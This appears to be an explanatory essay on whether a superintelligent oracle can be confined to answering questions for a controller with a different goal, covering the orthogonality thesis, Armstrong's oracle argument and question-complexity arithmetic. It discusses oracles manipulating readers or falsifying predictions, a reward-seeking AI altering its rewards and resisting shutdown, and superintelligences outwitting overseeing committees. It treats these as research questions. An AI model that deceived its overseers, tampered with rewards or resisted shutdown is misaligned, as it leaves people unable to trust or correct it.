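# Whether an intelligent system can be confined to answering questions for a goal it does not share

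## The question and the terms it needs

In the study of artificial intelligence, an oracle is a highly capable system that can affect the world only by answering questions. Researchers took up the idea as a safety measure, because a machine that only answers looks less dangerous than one that acts. The idea has since also been used in a dispute about whether great intelligence comes with particular goals. If people could confine a very intelligent system to answering questions, and someone with quite different goals could use the answers, then the system's own goals would have less effect on how its intelligence is used than one might expect.

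Suppose a computer program is about as capable as an average adult. It can read a balance sheet, place orders and hire staff, and its only goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. It can also question a second system, which is far more intelligent than any human, cares only about human welfare, and can do nothing except answer questions. The program asks what would happen if it bought a certain steel mill, reads the answer, and decides whether to buy. The program is the controller, the less capable outer system that has the goal, asks the questions and acts on the answers. The second system is the oracle, or answerer, and the two together make up the combined system. Paperclips are a stock example in this literature. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces the example to a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

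An answerer devoted to human welfare has an obvious reason to mislead a controller that would turn everything into paperclips if it could. An answerer with no aims would have no such reason, but some writers doubt that anything could be that intelligent without aims. Even if the answers are good, it is unclear whether the pair amounts to one very intelligent mind that wants paperclips or a mediocre mind with an excellent adviser.

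### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The definition does not include whether the ends are worthwhile. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is wholly indifferent to those that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit argued that such a preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, and holds only that the man need not be unintelligent, since he may be superb at getting what he wants. Similarly, someone who calls making paperclips a stupid goal is judging the goal, and a system that had it could still plan better than anyone else.

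Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thinks "efficiency" would be a better word than "intelligence", which he keeps only because it is the established term. His *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) also gives rough definitions. A human-level AI does any task at least as well as an average human, and a superhuman one beats the best human at all or almost all tasks, including writing novels and running companies. The controller in the paperclip case is human-level. The oracle is superhuman, with the qualification that it could run a company only by telling someone else how.

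A final goal is what a system pursues for its own sake. For the controller, money, steel and the mill are only means to making paperclips (the literature calls these instrumental goals), and it would drop any of them for a better one. Bostrom also argues that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in existence. This is consistent with the view that final goals can be almost anything, because it is a claim about instrumental goals.

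By Armstrong's informal test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, then making ice cream is one of its goals. The test is hard to apply to an oracle because an observer sees only its answers. A hidden goal would show up, if at all, as a gradual shift in what happens to the people who follow its advice.

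### What counts as an oracle

The word "oracle" has an older meaning in computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can compute in principle. In 1939 Alan Turing imagined a computing machine that could stop and "call the oracle" to get past a step that no machine can compute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, he would not describe the oracle's nature except to insist that "it cannot be a machine". An AI oracle, by contrast, is a machine with limited computing power that can be wrong and may have aims of its own.

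Some current work draws on both senses. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, describe an AI that "acts as an oracle" by giving public advice to a defender and an attacker in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. The AI has more computing power than either player and aims to help only the defender. They prove that, for almost all games of this type, advice good enough to let the defender always work out her best strategy also lets an attacker of at least equal ability work out his. The proof requires that the AI cannot tell who is reading. An oracle talking to a paperclip controller may know who is reading, so the result does not carry over directly, but it is a clear example of answers helping someone the answerer would rather not help.

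LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, an entry in an online community's encyclopedia, credits Bostrom with the AI sense of "oracle". In *Re: Passive AI*, a mailing-list message from December 2005, Bostrom (2005) thought it easier to specify the goal of answering questions, under simple constraints, than the goal of remaking the world as humanity would ideally wish. The message sketches an instruction to find the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using certain circuits and certain sources of information, and print ten pages. Bostrom liked the idea of hearing from a superintelligence "what would happen if we did various things" before anyone launched something irreversible. Michael Wilson, Bostrom's correspondent, was more worried, and wrote that asking an oracle for a plan of action lets it optimise reality with the questioner as the intermediary.

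Bostrom and Wilson had different kinds of question in mind. A prediction question has the form "what would happen if we did X?" A planning question has the form "what should we do to bring about Y?" The controller's question about the steel mill is a prediction question, so the controller still has to think of the mill and judge the result. If it had asked how to get the most paperclips, the oracle would have chosen what to do.

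Definitions of an oracle also differ on whether the answers have to be true. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. Armstrong's 2013 definition also requires the answers to be accurate. Under that definition, a system that lies is not an oracle, so the worry that an oracle might lie becomes a worry about whether anyone could build one. The 2012 definition suits this report better because it leaves open whether the answers are truthful, and much of the dispute depends on that question.

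Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares oracles with two other designs, genies and sovereigns. According to Grace's summary for a reading group, *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, while a sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of aims that may reach far into the future. A genie ordered to make paperclips would buy a mill itself, whereas an oracle would leave the purchase to its controller.

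The boundary is less sharp than these labels suggest. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) classes a question-answering machine as an agent if it interacts with a persistent world, with text as its actions. Heitzig (2026) observes in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that people consult an oracle because they want its answer to influence them. So an oracle does affect the world through its readers, though by definition it has no other way to do so.

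### The orthogonality thesis and its rivals

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom stated in 2012, is the claim that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is, with perhaps a few exceptions. Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as orthogonal axes of a graph, meaning axes at right angles, where nearly every point stands for an agent that could logically exist. One such agent is a brilliant one whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence whatever goal one likes would be easy in practice.

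Bostrom compares the thesis with David Hume's view that a belief alone never moves anyone to act without some desire. If Hume is right, the paperclip controller could learn every fact about human suffering, become far cleverer than its makers, and go on making paperclips, because none of those facts would give it a different desire. It would then be wrong to object that enough intelligence would bring certain beliefs and that those beliefs would bring certain motives.

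The thesis does not need Hume to be right, though. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or might be extremely intelligent without ever forming them. Bostrom treats moral facts in the same way. Even if nobody could fully grasp them without acting on them, a system might be excellent at prediction and planning but lack the faculty needed to grasp them. This reply depends heavily on the thin definition of intelligence. A critic who thinks that understanding value is part of being intelligent will feel that Bostrom has defined the disagreement away, and to some extent he has. But the thin definition is still the relevant one for predicting what a powerful system will do.

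*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a more empirical objection to any absolute separation of intelligence from values. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, and intelligence comes with values already in it. This is plausible as a description of animals, but it does not show that a mind with other values is impossible, which a refutation of Bostrom would require. The objection has more force against the idea that any process for producing minds could produce them with any goal.

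Armstrong concedes that the literal thesis is false and defends a narrower one, that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer intrinsically to the agent's own intelligence. The second condition excludes an agent that wants above all to be much less efficient, or one that wants to impress people who want it to be less efficient. The first of these agents might start out intelligent but would not stay so for long, and it is hard to see how it would have become intelligent. The complexity condition excludes goals that would severely impair any agent that held them, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or one that the agent needs twenty years to look up each time it checks its goal. Both conditions allow impossible goals, so an intelligent agent can try to disprove a basic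 law of logic, though it will fail. Wanting paperclips easily meets both conditions.

The narrower thesis is about which agents can exist, and does not imply that an agent could move freely from one goal to another. Armstrong also distinguishes agents that could exist from agents that people could build, and makes a weaker claim about the second group.

Two rival theses concern what people could build. Incompleteness is the claim that there are large categories of goals that no human-designed superintelligence could have. Convergence is the stronger claim that every superintelligence humans could build would end up with one of a small set of goals. By "small", Armstrong means smaller than the range of present human motivations, which includes those of religious saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. Believers in convergence usually expect the goals to be moral. Armstrong's example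 is A. Kornai, who starts from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being or else be inconsistent.

Incompleteness is enough to contradict orthogonality, but people are often arguing about convergence. Someone who accepts convergence expects that no human-built superintelligence could want paperclips, unless paperclips are in the small set of goals it allows. Someone who accepts only incompleteness can grant that a paperclip maximiser is possible and still hold that other goals are not. An argument against both therefore has to work for goals in general, with paperclips only as an example.

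### Three ways to confine an answerer

Confinement means restricting a system to answering questions. The oldest approach, which the literature calls "boxing", limits the system from outside through physical isolation, no network access and a narrow text channel. These limits do not change the system's motives. The oracle in the paperclip case might want to shut the controller down, but it can only write. Its writing is the weak point because a clever enough answer can manipulate the reader. The LessWrong entry lists such manipulation among the dangers that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discuss.

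Another approach is to shape the system's motives so that it answers because it wants to. Bostrom's 2005 instruction is an early example. Its clauses about five seconds and particular circuits address the risk that a system that simply wanted correct answers might want more computing power to find them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, warned that such a system could convert all the matter outside its box into computers. The oracle in the paperclip case has not had its motives shaped this way. It wants human welfare, and answering is all it can do, so truthful answers are hard to secure.

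The most recent approach tries to make an answerer without motives. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a system to estimate how probable statements are, given a fixed body of data. The predictor is disinterested in the sense that its training never rewards the effects its answers have on the world. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with earlier oracle research, which took a fully formed superintelligence and tried to contain it. *The Scientist AI*, an overview from LawZero, the organisation where several of them work, divides agency into affordances (what a system is able to do), goal-directedness and intelligence, and aims to limit the first two while pursuing the third. Boxing limits only affordances. Whether goal-directedness can be separated from intelligence is in dispute. In reply to an older version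 of the idea, Yudkowsky argued that an AI needs goals in order to decide how to think.

Confinement matters to the orthogonality thesis because it could separate an intelligent system's goals from the effects of its intelligence. Suppose convergence is true, and every superintelligence people could build ends up caring about human welfare. If people could still confine one to giving truthful answers, a controller whose goal is to make paperclips could use its predictions. An answerer without motives would challenge convergence even before a controller used it, since a superintelligence with no final goal does not have one of the few goals that convergence allows. It would also have no objection to the paperclips. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their safety guarantees do not rule out using the predictor as part of a system that does have goals. Armstrong drew the general conclusion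 in 2013 that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must also deny that oracles can be built.

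## The argument from an oracle to an agent with any goal

Armstrong's claim that denying the orthogonality thesis means denying that anyone could build an oracle rests on two short paragraphs of the 2013 paper. Just before them, Armstrong argues more directly against convergence. Anyone who has a goal G and can build a superintelligence will want it to have G too, and will guard against the goal drifting. Convergence requires all these efforts to fail, even when the designers know about the danger. Armstrong finds that very unlikely, but admits that the reasoning is weaker against incompleteness, because it is easier to believe that a superintelligence cannot have some types of goal than that it cannot have almost any. The oracle argument avoids the problem of giving a superintelligence a goal, since the goal stays in the controller.

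Split into steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. People could build an oracle that answers questions accurately, including questions about what a given decision would lead to.
2. They could attach the oracle to a human-level AI that has goal G.
3. The human-level AI could ask the oracle what would result from each of its options, and take the option that best achieves G.
4. The combined system would then be a superintelligent AI with goal G.

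If the steps hold for almost any G, then people who can build an oracle can also build a superintelligence with almost any goal.

The argument assumes that human-level AIs can have almost any goal, which Armstrong defends separately. Humans already want a wide range of things, and a designer could copy a human mind and then push its desires further. To get a paperclip maximiser, Armstrong suggests starting with a charity worker who is obsessed with saving lives but has no wish to meet the people saved, and replacing the goal of saving lives with making paperclips. He calls this speculative, but the assumption is much easier to accept for human-level AIs than for superintelligences, since history is full of people of ordinary ability with strange or terrible goals. Someone who thinks that intelligence makes a mind moral only above some high threshold has no reason to deny that a human-level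 controller could want paperclips.

Armstrong also uses an idealised version of the pair, in a part of the paper about which agents could exist in theory. A supercomputer outside the universe, with unlimited computing power, calculates the future, like the demon Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814. It advises an obedient agent inside the universe, and together they pursue the agent's goal as well as anything could. Nobody could build this, so it supports only the claim that such agents are conceivable. With the oracle argument, Armstrong tries to reach a similar result using machines that people might actually build.

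### Choosing by asking

In the 2012 draft of the paper, Armstrong describes the controller as going through its possible actions, having the oracle check the outcomes, and choosing the best. As a formula, the rule is

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_{w} P(w \mid a)\, G(w)$$

Here $A$ is the set of options the controller has thought of, $w$ is a possible outcome, $P(w \mid a)$ is the probability the oracle gives $w$ if the controller takes option $a$, and $G(w)$ is the controller's score for $w$. For each option, the controller multiplies the score of every outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the option with the highest total, $a^*$. For the paperclip controller, $G(w)$ is the number of paperclips.

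Suppose the controller can afford to buy the steel mill or lease a wire factory, but not both. The controller estimates that the mill has a 90% chance of yielding 20 million paperclips and a 10% chance of yielding 2 million, for an average of 18.2 million. It expects about 8 million from the factory, so without advice it would buy the mill. The oracle predicts a long strike at the mill and lowers the chance of 20 million to 30%, which cuts the average to 7.4 million. It gives the factory a 90% chance of yielding 9 million and a 10% chance of yielding 1 million, for an average of 8.2 million, so the controller leases the factory.

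The oracle supplied only the probabilities. A charity could use the same oracle in the same way by counting children vaccinated instead of paperclips. The controller supplied the options and the scores, which limits what the pair can do. A human-level controller will not think of every good option, and trying options one at a time could take a huge number of questions. The controller must also understand each predicted outcome well enough to score it, which is easy for paperclips and much harder for great novels.

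The formula does not include the oracle's goals, but they could still affect the result. An oracle that cared about human welfare might invent the strike to keep the controller away from the mill. The controller would apply the same rule to the false probabilities and could not tell that they were false.

### What a denier has to say about prediction

If there is some goal G that no human-built superintelligence could have, at least one step of the argument must fail for G. Armstrong places the failure in the first step, which would make oracles impossible to build. A critic might instead say that the combined system is not one agent, which is a separate dispute.

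Denying that oracles are possible is easier if the definition requires accurate answers, as Armstrong's 2013 definition does. A believer in convergence can then deny it without much discomfort, by saying that any superintelligence would be moral and so would not give accurate answers to a controller that wants to turn the world into paperclips. If the definition does not require accuracy, the believer has to claim only that nobody could get honest answers from an oracle for such a purpose, which is much less surprising than claiming that nobody could build a machine that answers questions.

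Armstrong also argues that every superintelligence, whatever it wants, must be able to think up actions, predict their consequences and choose among them. For example, a benevolent superintelligence deciding whether to block the sale of the mill would need to know how many paperclips the mill would make. So every superintelligence has the skill the controller needs. According to Armstrong, the denier must hold that people can give this skill only to AIs with certain goals, and that those AIs would lose it if their goals changed.

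This slightly overstates what the denier must claim. Someone could say that a superintelligence's goals never change, so it never has a chance to lose the skill. But then something must keep the goals fixed. Wei Dai, a frequent participant in these forum debates, suggested in a comment on the 2012 draft that this might be "philosophical ability", meaning the ability to solve confusing problems that resist formal treatment. Perhaps no mind can improve itself past a certain level without this ability, and perhaps it leads every mind that has it to settle on the same goal. Armstrong replied that one could substitute "mathematical ability", and asked what made the philosophical version more plausible. Dai answered that how to make decisions and what to want are both questions about what one ought to do, and that in the minds we know of, skill at one seems to go with a tendency to reflect on the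 other. Armstrong later granted that this was at least an argument, with a little evidence behind it.

Dai's suggestion is the best account in this exchange of how convergence could happen, but it does not rule out the combined system. The controller stays below the threshold and keeps its goal of making paperclips. Only the oracle would acquire the goal that all philosophically able minds share, so the argument would then depend on whether such an oracle would answer honestly.

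In a comment on Armstrong's short forum post *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence* (2012), Yudkowsky described what someone who denies orthogonality must believe, without mentioning an oracle. They must believe that there is one privileged criterion, x0, for choosing among outcomes, and that for every other criterion X it is "mysteriously impossible" to build a system that generates actions, predicts their consequences and uses X to choose among them. Armstrong replied that the paper would call this the "no Oracle, no general planning" position.

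Yudkowsky's version has one system with a replaceable part, so there is no second mind that might lie. But it assumes that designers can separate the part that chooses from the part that predicts, which might be hard in a mind produced by evolution or training. Dai objected in the same thread that the only practical ways of building a superintelligence might severely limit what goals it could have.

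In Arbital's encyclopedia article *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky later developed the idea with a thought experiment in which aliens offer humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips. How many paperclips a plan would produce is a question of fact, which someone can answer without any view on whether paperclips are worth having. The article's strong version of the thesis is that an agent that simply wants paperclips faces no difficulty beyond those the paid humans would face.

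A critic might reply that an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake would have to avoid noticing how pointless they are, and that this blind spot would limit its intelligence. Arbital says that the strong thesis would be false if this were right. The combined system would be much less exposed to the problem, because its oracle could reflect on paperclips to any depth. Any blind spot would be in the controller, which is no cleverer than an average person to begin with.

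There is now some mathematics behind the idea that skilled action requires a capacity to predict. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent in a finite environment where each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent accepts goals made of up to $n$ steps in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. It need not be perfect. For every goal, its chance of success has to be at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance any agent could have. They prove that someone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then recover each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

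$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For example, if an agent achieves at least half the best possible success rate on all goals of up to 101 steps, an observer can estimate the probability of a fifty-fifty transition to within 0.1.

The method is to give the agent either-or goals. Suppose someone wants to know how often a wire-bending machine jams. They tell the agent to make the machine jam either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times in a certain number of runs, and the agent's first move commits it to one of these outcomes. A competent agent commits to the more likely one. The questioner can raise $k$ until the choice flips and so learn roughly how often the machine jams, even if no part of the agent is recognisable as a model of the machine.

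Richens and colleagues note that anyone with an accurate model of this kind can use it to plan for any well-defined objective. This fits Armstrong's point, since the information does not depend on the goal for which the agent needed it. But the theorem assumes an agent that takes on whatever goal it is given, and a believer in convergence denies that superintelligences are like this. This difference matters less because the proof requires competence at only $n$ fairly simple goals, and a benevolent superintelligence would have to handle goals like these as means to its own ends. However, to extract the model, someone would have to give the superintelligence those goals and get it to cooperate.

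The theorem shows that a policy contains the information, but not whether the agent plans with it. Richens and colleagues also prove that the theorem fails for agents that care only about the next step, because their behaviour contains no information about the transition probabilities. In their experiments in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered a good model on average even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can see only in part, so an agent cannot avoid learning about its world by acting randomly. For agents that randomise, the proof requires $\delta$ to be below one half.

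### Other ways to join a goal to an intelligence

Armstrong describes several other systems in which an intelligence works for a goal it does not share. One is based on a person with a gun to their head, who will do almost anything but is as intelligent as before. It puts the gunman and the victim into one program. The gunman is a simple subroutine that measures progress towards G and punishes or erases the rest of the program if there is too little. The victim is a human-level AI that values its own survival above everything else. It works towards G only to survive, but the program as a whole pursues G.

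This works only if a simple mechanism can measure G, which is true of paperclips but not of most things people care about. The victim must also be unable to disarm the gunman or tamper with the measurements. Armstrong offers the design for human-level AIs, for which that assumption is reasonable. A superintelligent victim would have a much better chance of getting free.

An employee's relation to a corporation is a milder case. People have organised the logistics of genocides for a salary, and written emotional press releases they did not agree with at all. In a program, the salary could be a number in an internal reward channel, and the corporation could have any goal it could measure. Armstrong adds that if the employee or the victim were anything like a human, it would soon adopt the imposed goal as its own, as hostages with Stockholm syndrome do. The program would then no longer need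 the corporation or the gunman.

The corporate design assumes that the employee can get the reward only by doing the work. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains why this may stop being true as the employee becomes more capable. A bear cub will do tricks for fish, but a full-grown bear may realise that it can take the fish from the trainer's hands. An AI that works for rewards may realise that the rewards are values in a computer's memory, and that it could get far more by changing them. It would then have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. So rewards are a plausible way to direct a human-level AI, but relying on them would be risky with a superintelligence.

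For superintelligences, Armstrong suggests having a large committee of human-level AIs, all dedicated to G, check everything the superintelligence does. Anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must then believe that the superintelligence could always trick the committee, however thorough its checks. Armstrong concedes that a "fantastically superhuman" AI could, and claims only that the committee would work for moderate superintelligences or if extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

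Even then the committee has a weakness that Armstrong does not discuss. It can reject a bad plan for making paperclips, but it cannot make the superintelligence think of a good one. A benevolent superintelligence could offer mediocre plans, and a human-level committee might never know that better ones existed.

Another proposal is to promise an AI a reward and then withhold it. A moral AI that loves humans might agree to pursue G for one day if it expected a good enough reward afterwards. Its behavior that day depends only on its program and its inputs, so the operators could make the offer, run the AI for the day, switch it off without giving the reward, and start again the next morning with a fresh copy. Armstrong says this fails only if it is possible to create an algorithm that does certain things when it will stay on afterwards, but impossible to create one that does the same things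 when it will be switched off.

That would be strange, but a believer in convergence does not have to say it, because the AI might refuse in both cases. A superintelligence that hears such an offer can consider what sort of people would make it, and may conclude that they are probably lying. The argument needs an input that would persuade the AI to help, and it is not obvious that one exists, especially for goals that a moral AI would find appalling.

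Armstrong also imagines a superintelligence whose goals concern only a fictional world, such as a game that people control. They could give it what it wants in the game in exchange for advice about the real world. But if all superintelligences end up caring about human welfare, none of them cares only about a game, so using this design to refute that view assumes that the view is false. Armstrong accepts that anyone who holds this view must say that an AI will always come to care about things in the real world, and counts this as another point against it.

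A footnote in the 2013 paper adds a design for readers who think convergence sets in above a certain level of intelligence. A society of closely linked AIs, each below that level, could be highly intelligent as a group and still pursue any goal. This assumes that a group can be far more capable than its members, and that whatever makes a single mind converge does not also make a group converge.

Armstrong admits that the one-day copies and the fictional world may seem weaker than the rest, but argues that a denier must reject these and every other trick anyone could think of. This is easier than the number of tricks suggests, because the gunman, the corporation, the committee and the false promise all require a weaker system to control a stronger one. A denier who believes that superintelligences can always outwit human-level overseers can reject all four for that reason.

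### Whether uncontrollability is an objection

Armstrong made this connection openly in the forum post on which Yudkowsky commented. He argued that if every superintelligence inevitably converges on a true code of morality, its creators can do nothing to prevent that convergence, so the superintelligence is uncontrollable. He did not think the argument was strong, but he found it "kinda neat" and had not seen it in this form before.

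The commenter JGWeissman thought the inference was obviously correct and asked what purpose it served. JGWeissman had understood that people who believe in convergence accept and welcome the conclusion, because they want an AI smart enough to discover morality for itself and would not want to overrule it if it did.

Armstrong answered that the argument was useful against moral realists who doubt that AI could be very powerful. Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks. JGWeissman asked who believed both that superintelligences would converge on morality and that people could control them. Another commenter, thomblake, explained why many moral realists expect convergence. On their view, morality is what one ought to do, so an agent that knows what is moral and does not suffer from weakness of will acts accordingly. A superintelligence would know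 more than humans about morality, as about everything else, so it would behave better than they do. JGWeissman pointed out that this explains the belief in convergence but not the belief that people could control superintelligences, and thomblake agreed. Armstrong said that he knew quite a few people who held both beliefs and had not thought through the implications, but he named none.

The argument works against people who hold both beliefs, but it does little to persuade anyone who is happy to give up control. But even they may have some reason to want control. Eugine_Nier, another participant, pointed out that an AI might destroy the earth before it finished converging on the true morality.

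Another commenter, XiXiDu, responded with a parallel. If a superintelligent oracle will inevitably return the same answer to the same question, its creators can do nothing to make it return a different one. Nobody would call this a worrying loss of control, because giving correct answers is part of what makes it an oracle. XiXiDu argued that if there is an objective morality, acting morally might likewise be part of being superintelligent, and an AI altered to act otherwise would just be less intelligent. Armstrong replied that the parallel needs the extra condition that the system remains an oracle. With that condition added, he thought the claim was either true by definition or based on a premise that almost everyone rejects.

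A commenter called khafra gave a better answer, agreeing that nobody could build a working AI that gets three when it adds one and one. But people can build AIs that use correct arithmetic for very different purposes. The same software for mapping a building and tracking a robot's position in it works whether the robot is rescuing people or hunting them.

Arbital draws a similar distinction. It concedes that some arguments for orthogonality, such as the one from the huge number of possible minds, would equally support minds that believe two plus two is five. But such a mind makes worse predictions about the world, whereas a mind can prefer paperclips to people without getting any fact about the world wrong.

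A moral realist may say that the paperclip controller gets a moral fact wrong. The oracle argument can allow for that. Suppose the oracle knows every moral truth and therefore cares about human welfare. The controller never asks it about morality. If the oracle volunteers that paperclips are worthless, the controller may carry on anyway, as many criminals do after hearing that crime is wrong. XiXiDu's parallel supports Armstrong's argument here, because if an oracle cannot help returning the correct answer, it returns the correct answer about the steel mill to whoever asks.

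### Answerers with and without goals

Whether an oracle can avoid answering correctly depends on whether it has goals. If it does, and they conflict with the controller's, someone has to make it answer honestly, even though it may foresee what the controller will do with the answers. A believer in convergence can consistently say that this will never succeed, but the paperclip controller needs only one benevolent superintelligence that people can force to answer truthfully. The believer also cannot allow an oracle that is honest because its only final goal is to give correct answers, since that would be a superintelligence with a goal other than the moral ones.

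An answerer with no goals, such as the disinterested predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose, would not need to be forced to be honest. It would already have great intelligence without a goal, and anyone with a controller could give it one. If a user needs a system that acts, separate code around the predictor supplies the agency.

In their design, that code also works as a guardrail. It withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the chance of a specified harm by more than a set amount. A paperclip controller that had to go through the guardrail might get no answer about the steel mill, but one with direct access to the predictor would get an answer. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse by humans from their safety argument.

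Defending convergence against this kind of answerer requires denying that it could be superintelligent. Yudkowsky's argument that an AI needs goals to decide how to think gives that denial some support. Arbital notes that choosing which experiments to run seems to require ranking them, and a critic could argue that such a ranking is already a goal. Arbital holds that an agent can rank them by how much they help with a further goal, such as making paperclips, but an answerer without goals has no such goal to rank them by.

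## What the outer system must ask, and how many questions it takes

An answerer with no reason to lie would still be of limited use to a controller that did not know what to ask. Armstrong's argument requires the combined system to pursue G better than any human could, but the controller, which is the part that has G, is only about as capable as an average adult. How much good answers can compensate for the controller's limited ability depends on what it can ask.

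Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2012 paper distinguishes prediction questions from planning questions, which it calls "predictions" and "problems" respectively. Armstrong's argument uses only prediction questions. This can be a severe restriction, because the controller has to think of the plans.

### One working plan in a trillion

Suppose each plan available to the controller is a string of 40 ones and zeros, like the settings of 40 switches at the steel mill, and exactly one string works. There are $2^{40}$ strings, about 1.1 trillion, and trying a plan that fails rules out only that plan.

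A controller that can ask for a working plan needs one question. If it can only ask "would this plan work?", it has to test the strings one at a time. On average it will find one that works about halfway through, after roughly $2^{39}$ questions, or 550 billion. At one question a second, that takes more than 17,000 years.

The controller can also find a working plan with 40 yes-or-no questions. It first asks whether a working plan begins with 0. If the answer is yes, it asks whether one begins with 00. If the answer is no, the first digit must be 1, so it asks about 10. Each answer settles one digit. Fewer yes-or-no questions could not guarantee finding the plan, because 39 answers can distinguish at most $2^{39}$ cases. For plans of 80 digits the controller would need 80 questions, whereas trying plans one by one at a million a second would take about 19 billion years.

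Complexity theorists call this a search-to-decision reduction, because it replaces a search for something with yes-or-no questions about whether it exists. The standard example is a logical formula with many true-or-false variables. Suppose a machine can always tell whether some setting of the variables makes a formula true. To find that setting, someone can set the first variable to true, ask whether the formula can still be made true, switch the variable to false if it cannot, and move on to the next. The reduction assumes that the machine answers instantly, but an AI needs time to compute each answer.

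That work can be enormous. "Does a working plan begin with 0?" is a question about 550 billion plans, and an answerer that could only forecast one plan at a time might have to go through all of them. The reduction therefore moves the search from the controller to the answerer. The answerer also needs to know what the controller counts as success in order to tell whether a plan works. Although phrased as a request for a fact, the question requires almost as much of the answerer as a planning question does.

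The same method works for plans made of steps. Ten steps with twenty options each allow about 10 trillion plans. If the controller can ask how many paperclips it could still make after each possible first step, it can choose the step with the highest answer, repeat this for each later step, and finish after 200 questions. But "could still make" refers to the best possible continuation, so the answerer has to find that continuation or at least work out how many paperclips it would produce.

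The answerer must also be reliable, since one wrong answer about the 40-digit string sends the controller into a part of the list with no working plan. If each answer has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 40 are right is about 67%. If each has a 90% chance, it is about 1.5%. The controller can at least check the finished string with an ordinary prediction question and start again if it fails.

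### When the controller has to think of the plan

If the controller asks only for predictions, the combined system can do no better than the best plan the controller thinks of. This hardly matters for some tasks. An investor who picks one share each morning from a list of a few thousand doesn't have to invent the options, and with accurate forecasts would soon outperform every human investor.

It also matters less when a forecast shows how to improve a plan. Suppose each of the 40 switches raised or lowered the mill's output independently of the others. The controller could ask for a forecast with any one setting of the switches, then for a forecast with each switch changed in turn, and it would know the best setting after 41 prediction questions. Real plans usually fall between these extremes. If the oracle predicts a strike, for example, the controller learns what to fix and can ask what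 would happen if it raised wages first.

Inventing a new alloy or a new kind of factory is harder, because the controller may never think of anything close to a good design. Suppose the quality of its ideas follows a bell curve. On average, the best of a thousand ideas would be about 3.2 standard deviations better than its typical idea. The best of a million would be only about 4.9 better, despite taking a thousand times as many questions. Picking the best of many ideas could make an ordinary planner look brilliant at ordinary tasks, but it is much less likely to produce an idea that needs knowledge the controller lacks.

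A clever controller could get around this by asking about better planners. It could ask, for example, "What would the world's best metallurgists recommend if we paid them to study this mill for ten years?" This is a prediction question, but an accurate answer would contain a plan. The predicted metallurgists would do the optimising. The pair could then plan only as well as the best planner that the controller thinks to ask about and the oracle can predict. This seems enough to take the pair well beyond an average adult, but it does not obviously make full use of an oracle far cleverer than any metallurgist.

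In 2012 a commenter called private_messaging raised a broader objection under Armstrong's forum post on uncontrollable superintelligence. Yudkowsky had described a system that generates actions, predicts their consequences and selects among them. private_messaging replied that this approach has "incredibly low payoff per computation", and that even with $10^{40}$ operations such a system would be "dumber than a housecat on many tasks". Working backwards from the desired outcome to the action is vastly faster than trying actions, but it is only possible for some problems. The commenter also expected that if such a system ever became smart enough to improve itself, it would start by replacing this design.

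The arithmetic supports the complaint about blind search. At one operation per plan, $10^{40}$ operations would not be enough to try every 140-bit string (about 18 typed characters). But a human-level controller would not search blindly. It would propose buying a mill long before a random string of letters. A planning question avoids the problem more completely, because the oracle can work backwards where possible. Whether the controller and oracle together could be as efficient as a single agent built for the same goal is a separate dispute.

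Planning questions weaken Armstrong's argument, though. His case for the oracle was that every superintelligence needs to predict consequences, whatever it wants. But a benevolent superintelligence doesn't need a detailed design for turning as much steel as possible into paperclips for its own purposes, and to produce one it must represent G and optimise for it. Armstrong covers this case by saying that a denier must believe, among other things, that nobody can repurpose a superintelligence's planning abilities. That is less absurd than believing that nobody can get a forecast out of one, just as a person may be willing to estimate how much damage a bomb would do and still refuse to design it.

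### Answers the controller can use

Both types of question work only if the controller can understand the reply. Under Armstrong's rule, the controller scores each outcome, so it needs a description in terms it can score. A superintelligent oracle might think about the steel mill in concepts that no human has, and a faithful report in those concepts would not help a controller that counts paperclips.

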